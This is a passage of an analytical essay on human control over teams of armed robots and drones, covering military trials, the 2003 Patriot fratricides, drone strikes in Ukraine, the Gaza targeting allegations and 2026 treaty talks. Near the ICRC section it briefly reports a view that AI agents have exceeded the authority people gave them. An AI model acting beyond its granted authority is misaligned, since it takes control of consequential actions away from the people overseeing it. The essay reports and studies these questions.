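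Companies use similarly loose language. NextGen Defense describes a promotional film that the American firm Scout AI released of its Fury software. After confirming a person's orders, the software sent ground vehicles to hiding places and launched drones from them to look for a target. One drone then attacked while another watched and produced a report. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* says the software arranges these steps by itself while "keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision". This wording does not make clear whether the drone waited for a person's approval before attacking, and the company had no reason to include failed attempts in a promotional film.

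The demonstration closest to an autonomous weapon involved a single truck. In August 2026, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, drones attacked a self-driving Ford F-250 built to clear mines, and the truck destroyed them with an automated turret, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). This resembles Canning's proposal that machines should target only machines. Sharkey's objection to that proposal does not apply here because nobody is holding a drone in flight, though a missed shot could still hit someone on the ground.

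| Trial or project | Machines | People in command | What software did | Who approved fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Campbell, 2021 | Up to about 100 at a time, some or all simulated | Usually one, with many helpers | Chose robots and routes, read the codes | No real weapons |
| Fort Knox, 2026 | Four ground vehicles, three with drones | One operator, perhaps with others watching | Moved and detected | The operator (simulated rocket) |
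| Fort Bragg, 2026 | One truck, attacked by drones | Unclear | Drove, ran the turret | Unclear |
| Orchestrator | A mixed fleet with no fixed size | One, as a goal | Is meant to turn plain orders into commands | Unclear |
| Fury film | Several ground vehicles and drones | Unclear | Positioned the vehicles, searched, arranged the attack | Unclear after the first order |

Some other claims involve larger numbers of drones. Chinese accounts describe one soldier directing about 200 drones, and a system called Atlas with 96. In Germany, a US Army ground robot launched 18 drones. The British Army has a test bed of eight drones, and the German arms maker Rheinmetall has a swarm that takes spoken orders. The number of drones launched does not indicate how many the soldier could follow afterwards.

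### Jamming, deception and civilians

No team in these trials is known to have faced an enemy jamming its radio links, but the OFFSET team lost its links by accident, which gives some idea of what jamming might do. At one point the team kept issuing orders while the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. Working from outdated positions is tolerable when robots are looking for printed codes, but not when a commander has to approve a strike.

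DARPA studied lost communication links in CODE, an earlier programme for teams of drones. In tests in Arizona, reported in 2019, drones that had lost most or all contact with their commander continued the mission using the plan they already had. This means a mission can continue despite jamming, but armed drones that lose contact would still have to keep their weapons locked or rely on approval given in advance.

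The trials also did not test deception. The mock enemy at Fort Campbell disabled robots in large numbers, but each code always had the meaning listed in the table. A real enemy could hide fighters among people fleeing, or work out which shapes the software detects and make civilians' cars resemble them. The commander would then need to notice that the software kept making the same mistake, a situation that did not arise in the trials.

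No published trial has measured how often a commander of a robot team approves an attack on a civilian. An army could measure this with the test suggested earlier, in which volunteers play farmers and fighters in a mock village. If the software proposed *n* farmers as targets and the commander rejected them all, the army could be 95 per cent confident that his true rate of approving such attacks was below about 3/*n*, provided that the cases were independent and similar. The army would need 30 farmers to show a rate below one in ten, and 300 to show a rate below one in a hundred.

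If only one nomination in ten is a farmer, as in the earlier example, the commander has to review 3,000 nominations to see 300 farmers. At 90 seconds each, that takes 75 hours. The army could shorten the exercise by making a larger share of the nominations farmers, or by dividing the nominations among several commanders. But with a larger share of farmers, the commander would probably be more alert in the exercise than in a war.

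## What the record of combat shows

Unlike the trials, combat involves live weapons among real people, but it is much harder to study because the army that fired usually keeps the records and its enemy often has the wreckage. The best evidence comes from a case more than twenty years old, in which the machines were stationary missile launchers.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. One switch sets whether its crew is in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (automatic mode). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

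The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

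The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The board also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant only that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

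The F-18 was lost even though commanders had added a safeguard after the Tornado's loss. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was asked by the Army to study what had gone wrong with its crews. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone made a launcher ready.

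Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters who gave orders to several batteries, told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

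Unlike the Tornado's attackers, who approved a wrong identification, the tactical director approved an attack without realizing it. His is the closest well-documented case to one commander in charge of many armed machines. His order reached several batteries at once, and he had lost track of how they would respond. He had to remember only two settings, the mode and the state of the launchers, whereas a commander of thirty robots might have to remember which of them had permission to fire, where, and for how long.

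An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He traced the problem to the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it, and then reduced the crews' training and experience.

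*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified targets, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army's investigators concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Patriot's error rate depends on whether one divides by engagements or by friendly flights. American units fired in 11 engagements, and two of these, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the same war, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. The rates differ so much because there were only nine ballistic missiles to shoot at but tens of thousands of friendly flights, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced two of the 11 engagements. The same effect appears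 in the earlier example of software scanning a district for ten fighters.

The Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage, but it recommended more human control because the operating procedure had been largely automatic. Hawley is less sure that this is enough. In his view, a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", and people are poor at watching for rare failures however well they are trained. The Army later taught crews to question the software, but similar incidents happened in tests, especially when something unexpected came up.

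Hawley is not against automation. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrived at once, a crew that tried to judge each one would be overwhelmed. After a battery shot down the F-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, and they shot down no further friendly aircraft. They also did not fire at anything else, and Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

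The evidence on Patriot is unusually good because the side that fired also investigated the incidents, though some of the full reports are classified. It concerns allied airmen rather than civilians, and crews who had about a minute to decide.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with small drones smuggled into the country in wooden cabins on lorries. The operation used roughly as many people as machines, although it is sometimes described as a swarm. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025) that it involved 117 drones and "a corresponding number of drone operators". Burak Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute accordingly calls it a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy.

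The pilots were outside Russia and controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that commands sent this way arrived late, so free autopilot software kept each drone level and on course until the next command arrived. CSIS thinks image-recognition software probably also helped the pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks. Ukrainian planners had studied bombers of the same types in a museum. But CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone finished its attack by itself, and CEPA, another policy institute, found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final dive.

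The damage is also in dispute. Zelenskyy put it at more than 40 aircraft. Open-source estimates cited by CEPA give at least 22, and The Kyiv Independent, which could not confirm the official figure, counted at least 21. All these targets were military, but the lorries endangered civilians, because Russian drivers had delivered them without knowing what was inside, and the lorries blew up after the launch.

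Spider's Web is therefore good evidence of what small drones can do when each has its own pilot. Ukraine is very short of soldiers, yet it found about 117 pilots for an operation it had planned for a year and a half. The planners would have had good reasons to use software that let ten people do the same job, if it had been ready and reliable.

### Swarms and small crews in Ukraine

Robert Tollast, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, concludes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. A Ukrainian specialist told him that the combat swarm was "the holy grail". In Tollast's view, existing software lets one operator direct several machines, but they do not react collectively to new situations as a true swarm would.

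He gives the example of long-range attacks, in which one team or even one operator can use a planning app to direct tens of fixed-wing drones. The app saves a lot of planning time, but the attack may involve very few decisions about targets. A planner who sends twenty drones to one fuel depot has chosen one target, and could have spent all morning studying it. The number of drones per operator is similar to that in Sharkey's warning, but the work is closer to planning an artillery barrage.

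In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on a closer match to a small robot team. One drone unit said it had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times. The unit typically flew three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target area, and the drones decided among themselves which would strike and when. The mission took three people instead of the nine it would otherwise have needed, but that is still one person for every drone.

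Robots have replaced infantry in some ground actions. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that in late 2025 armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days. Operators controlled them from safe locations, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called this a first in modern warfare. They had an interest in publicizing it, and The Cipher Brief does not report how many robots each operator controlled or what the robots shot at.

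Like the Predator, these robots keep soldiers out of danger but do not necessarily reduce the number needed. RUSI points out that each drone operator in Ukraine depends on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare. There is also strong pressure to move operators away from the front, since one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week.

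Software has gone furthest in finding targets. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy "assets" a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People then check the targets and decide what to attack. The Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted staff will approve whatever the software shows them.

At 90 seconds each, reviewing 12,000 items would take 300 hours. Eight people could do it in an ordinary working week if the work came in evenly, but one commander could not, since a week has only 168 hours. The volume alone therefore does not rule out real human review, but assigning all of it to one person would. The Cipher Brief sensibly suggests treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign, but it does not give the rate in Ukraine.

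Ukraine has accepted more autonomy for shooting down drones. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each target. A mass drone attack may leave no time for approvals, and waiting for them could lead to civilian deaths.

### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), first published in The New York Times, gives the fullest account. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and experts say that once it got close, it was to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognize. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

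There is fairly good physical evidence that the drones flew without a remote pilot. They had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside other Molniya drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Reporters photographed two of the modules, and Nvidia, which makes them, confirmed what they were.

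The evidence that the drones chose targets is weaker. A drone might carry a camera and a computer only to navigate by landmarks before diving at a fixed point, and investigators found terrain images for navigation in the module. The claim about targets therefore depends on the drone's code. Ukrainian officials say they examined the code and that it shows what the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the hardware but not the software. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

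Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story, but it may still be true. Both countries already use software that locks on to a target after a pilot has chosen it, so letting the software choose the target would not be a large step. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the Hornet, an American-designed drone used by Ukraine that can apparently pilot itself over occupied territory. According to Meduza, Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and no deaths have been reported so far.

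It is also uncertain whether the strike was the first of its kind. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. An earlier OECD entry, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), lists an incident in which drones of another type reportedly picked out and hit groups of people, including at markets. The entry is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. No publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

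Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, cite the attack as a sign of a slide towards weapons without meaningful human control. They argue that software which picks the target replaces human judgement rather than influencing it. That fairly describes the reported design but omits much of what caused the three deaths. Somebody chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and local air-defence officials say that Russia was deliberately aiming at civilian objects. If the software was looking for propane tanks, it did not select the student, who died because the drone missed.

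The six drones were probably closer to separate autonomous weapons launched at about the same time than to a swarm. If none of them was transmitting, they could not have coordinated by radio, and no commander could have redirected them or called them off. This makes no difference to the people at the petrol station, but it means we can learn little from the attack about whether one person can control a team.

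### Gaza and Libya

New Scientist reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used a swarm of drones in Gaza that May to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters, and called it the first use of such a swarm in combat. The report did not establish how many drones each soldier controlled, or whether software or soldiers picked the targets. Without those facts, we cannot tell whether the drones were a swarm in the strict sense or several well-coordinated drones with ordinary crews.

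The better-known allegations from Gaza concern lists of people. In an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on software called Lavender. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

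The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of very brief reviews. The six insiders' similar accounts are hard to dismiss, but the insiders are anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to check the records that could settle the matter.

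If the officers are right, headquarters chose short reviews for convenience. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or one working week for some 150 analysts, and a modern army can find that many people. The commander of a robot team in a firefight could not find even one more person to help, so he could be forced to keep reviews brief.

Lavender reportedly produced names, and the air force then attacked many of those people with ordinary bombs, often in their homes. Although Lavender did not command any robots, the allegations matter for robot teams because they describe a system that nominates targets and a human who approves them, which is the arrangement that defenders of human control usually propose. They also suggest that attacks based on a long target list can kill many civilians even when no autonomous weapons are used.

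The evidence for the claim about Libya is weaker. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. It did not say that the weapon had killed anyone in this mode, though many newspapers concluded that it had. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it could not attack a target until an operator pressed a button.

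### Civilians killed under full human control

In most of these cases, the number of machines was not what defeated human control. The table sets them side by side.

| Case | Machines per person | What the software did | Who or what was hit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | One battery, with a crew | Misidentified the aircraft | Two British airmen | Strong |
| F-18, 2003 | Several batteries under one officer | Reported a false missile and fired | One American pilot | Strong |
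| Spider's Web, 2025 | About one | Steadied the drones, perhaps helped to aim | Military aircraft | Good on control, disputed on damage |
| Ukrainian ground robots, 2025 | Unknown | Unclear, with people in remote control | Unknown | Officials' statements |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | About six drones, with no control after launch | Reportedly chose the exact target | Three civilians | From one side, partly checked |
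| Gaza swarm, 2021 | Unknown | Reportedly found and identified targets | Unclear | Press reports |
| Gaza target lists, from 2023 | No robot team | Reportedly nominated people | Civilians, number disputed | Anonymous officers, denied by the army |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Perhaps chose targets | No confirmed deaths | Disputed |

Much of what went wrong resulted from decisions made before anyone fired. Programmers set criteria that were too broad for Iraq, the Army trained crews to trust them, and whoever planned the Zaporizhzhia attack picked a petrol station. If the officers' account of Gaza is right, commanders there accepted a known error rate. A rule about who fires the weapon would not have changed any of these decisions, though it might have given someone a last chance to notice the result. The F-18 is the exception, because it would probably have survived if launching had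 required a separate order naming one target.

People with full control of a single drone have also killed many civilians. The pilot of a first-person-view drone sees through its camera until the moment of impact, so he should be able to avoid bystanders more easily than a gunner can. But the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian pilots hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call it a "human safari", and that a UN inquiry found war crimes and crimes against humanity. One pilot per drone and a live picture do not protect civilians if the pilot is trying to kill them. It is therefore unclear whether a pilot over Zaporizhzhia would have spared the student when he saw her running.

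Careful crews also make mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its commanders watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours, became convinced that the driver was preparing a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Nobody had rushed them through a queue of nominated targets, and they had far more time than the commander of a robot team is likely to get. *Meaning-less Human Control* studies the Patriot missile system and three cases in which air-defence crews shot down airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Those three crews, using partly automated systems, killed 764 people.

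A fair comparison sets a robot team against whatever weapon the army would otherwise have used. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. That argument is reasonable for shells, but a robot team might replace artillery in one battle and a drone with its own pilot in another. It could put civilians at less risk than the artillery but at more risk than the piloted drone.

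The number of civilians killed also depends on how often the army attacks. Suppose that artillery kills 40 civilians in 100 attacks and a robot team kills 20. If the robots are cheap enough that the army attacks 300 times instead, they will kill 60. Nobody has published real figures like these for robot teams, and the figures for other weapons come from such different wars and targets that they would be hard to compare.

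Nobody has firmly traced a civilian death to a team of armed robots under one commander. Zaporizhzhia comes closest, but the drones there had no commander once they were in the air and may not have been a team. This is only slightly reassuring, because armies have hardly used such teams yet. Even when they do, an investigator who finds dead civilians and a burnt-out drone may be unable to tell how many other machines its operator was watching.

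## What states require and what the treaty talks have produced

States have written rules about how a person must judge or control an attack, but none of the main texts directly limits how many armed robots one person may command. An investigator who found out how many machines an operator was watching would therefore have no set limit to compare the number with. A few of the texts could limit the number indirectly if armies applied them strictly.

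### The American directive

The United States probably has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

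Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drafters avoided the word "control". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, American officials find it misleading and too restrictive because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. A person can also have control without using judgement, or use judgement without having much control. An operator who steers a drone by hand and fires whenever the software prompts him has full control of the drone but judges nothing. The village commander who studies the farmyard and then lets his robots fire there for ten minutes has used his judgement but has little control over the individual shots. The directive could allow what the commander does, whereas a rule that required control over each attack might not.

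American officials say that the appropriate level of human input varies with the weapon, the mission and the function within one weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute study of American positions by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, gives the example of a system that shoots down drones, which may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles in search of a target) would need over a city. This flexibility is sensible, but it gives a commander no way to tell when his team has become too large.

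The directive requires training, realistic tests, checks of hardware and software, and a legal review. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive these approvals, but not the legal review. The 2023 version set up a working group to run the senior reviews, but DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was keeping quiet about them that autumn. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the reviews are.

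Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. A robot team counts as semi-autonomous if its commander selects every target, no matter how many robots it has.

The directive's other requirements still apply to the commander. Operators must have controls that a trained person can readily understand and that show what the system is doing. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorize or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. A strict tester could fail a team of forty under these requirements if its commander were shown to have lost track of it. But the directive does not require testers to find the team size at which the commander loses track.

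If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operators intended, it must stop or request further instructions. This works well for a single robot. In a team, a cloud of smoke could make twenty robots request instructions at once, when their commander already has too many decisions to make, so stopping would be much safer.

Michael Horowitz, who helped define human control in the 2015 primer, was by 2023 the Pentagon official in charge of this policy. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that it does not cover early research, including field experiments. Much of the experimental work on robot teams has probably not been covered by it.

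### American changes in 2026

American policy moved towards more autonomy in 2026. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting manual but did not publish the new version. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter adds that fast-moving wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but the manual does not supply them.

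A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the chapter could both be true, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. If so, the reply is no stronger than the Pentagon's older promise to leave the choice of targets to people "for the foreseeable future".

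In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". A swarm that obeyed one general's every order would meet that requirement, so the requirement does not protect civilians from a commander who wants to kill them. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the order put the obscure directive at the centre of an argument in Washington about whether the rules for military AI are adequate. The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 version remains the safest guide to what the directive requires.

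On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that the command will build and supply autonomous and robotic equipment for all the services. This will probably bring larger robot teams sooner, whatever happens to the directive.

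Two weeks later GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. These principles come from a 2021 memo, not Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the directive's "appropriate levels" also depend on officials understanding the term, and the office that teaches the responsible-AI principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

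### Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom

Russia opposes a binding treaty. In papers for earlier rounds of the Geneva talks, it argued that existing law is sufficient, that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons, and that autonomous weapons may make fewer mistakes than human operators. Arkin makes the last claim too, and Russia's version needs the same evidence as his.

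China says that it would support a binding instrument once "conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri calls this a calculated ambiguity, as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports. In a 2022 paper, China distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it described as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to change through learning. If a weapon had to meet all five criteria to count as unacceptable, almost none would, and the rules would allow a commander to send a hundred robots to hunt people through a town as long as the robots could be switched off.

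Israel has argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Like the United States, it prefers the term "human judgement".

The British position is closer to what campaigners want, at least in its wording. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, quotes a British policy document that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2013 Article 36 asked the British government to commit to "meaningful human control", and the Ministry of Defence now uses the phrase. But "context-appropriate" weakens the commitment, because the ministry decides what suits the context. British governments have also long maintained that existing law is adequate. NATO, to which Britain belongs, asks its members for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording.

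None of these positions includes a limit on the size of a robot team.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It wants states to restrict all other autonomous weapons. Under its 2021 position, the restrictions would cover the types of target, the presence of civilians, and the duration, area and scale of use. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time.

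The second ban, on attacking people, would rule out advance approval at the village, where the robots fire at armed men in the farmyard. It would not cover a turret that shoots down drones. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone at Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks rather than people, so the ban might not apply to it even though it killed three people. The restrictions on use near civilians would still apply.

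The limit on scale comes closer than anything in the national policies to limiting the number of robots. Each permission a commander gives would cover less, for instance a few attacks instead of fifty. But the limit does not set a maximum number of robots per person, and it applies only to autonomous weapons. A commander who approves each target is not using an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, so the limit would not apply.

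That leaves a loophole. An army could keep a banned weapon by having one soldier press a button to approve each attack. The stricter the ban on autonomous weapons, the more an army gains from such nominal approval. To close the loophole, a treaty would also need to define what counts as real approval. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the November conference, called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

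Supporters of a treaty have other reasons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that these weapons are fairly cheap to make, so they could multiply quickly. The UN human rights office expects armed groups and criminals to acquire weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, thinks the matter has become more urgent because AI agents have exceeded the authority people gave them.

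### What the experts drafted

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule.

In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The Dutch chair circulated a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

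The main dispute was over a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from a weapon's design to its use. At the March 2026 session the United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference matters because a commander with thirty robots can act in good faith, take all the care he has time for, and still not know what most of them are doing. If the text required control, a lawyer could at least argue that he had more robots than he could control.

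According to the Lieber Institute, the American delegation gives three reasons for its position. It says existing law already requires human judgement in applying the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It argues that fixed standards would hamper American forces against enemies who do not follow them. It also says that commanders, operators and legal advisers remain accountable for a weapon throughout its life.

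The first reason is right about the law, but existing law does not settle how much attention a commander owes each target, and a new rule could. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a treaty would also bind the adversaries who joined it. Russia also opposes a treaty, so each country can cite the other's opposition as a reason to stay out. The third holds only if a court can establish what the commander knew, which becomes harder as the robot team grows.

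Mako and Al-Thani think the flexible standard may work in short engagements, where an operator can stay focused. They doubt it would work in a long war with many nominated targets, and cite the disputed accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza. They expect the standard to become more a formality than a real constraint unless there are minimum rules for reviewing targets and stricter control of high-risk functions.

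In early September 2026 the experts agreed on a text, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They did not settle its legal nature. Because they work by consensus, either the United States had accepted language it refused in March or the other states had softened that language.

### The vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Only Russia, North Korea and Belarus had voted against an earlier, milder resolution that the full Assembly passed in December 2024.

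Such resolutions do not bind anyone. The 163 votes also overstate the support for a treaty, because a state can favour rules without wanting them to be binding. The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, a large majority but about 65 fewer than had voted for the resolution.

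Before the talks, in October, the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and the campaigners wanted a binding one within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups argued that states had to act before armies came to depend on the weapons. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

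The conference ended with a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Swiss ambassador who presided said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

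Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that advocacy groups put most of the blame for the slow pace on Russia. Before the meeting, Russia had also fought over procedure to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine there. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how members carry out existing rules.

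The campaigners are right that the mandate guarantees nothing, but it is fairly good for them compared with the American proposal. The deadline is two years away instead of five, and a binding protocol is still possible. However, any one of the 128 members can block that protocol in 2028, and at least three opposed it in 2026.

Supporters could then write a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Such a treaty might discourage the weapons, but it would bind only the countries that joined, not those most likely to field large robot teams.

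### If one person must approve every strike

The table shows how the main texts would apply to a commander with twelve armed robots, none of which can fire until he approves its target.

| Text | Legal force | Limit on robots per person | Effect on the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | None | Needs "appropriate" judgement but no senior approval for the weapon |
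| British policy | Internal policy | None | Needs meaningful control, in a form that suits the context |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | None | Needs judgement and care |
| Geneva draft wording (March 2026) | None so far | None stated | Might have too many robots to control |
| ICRC proposal | None | None, though it limits the scale of autonomous attacks | Mostly unaffected, because he approves each target |

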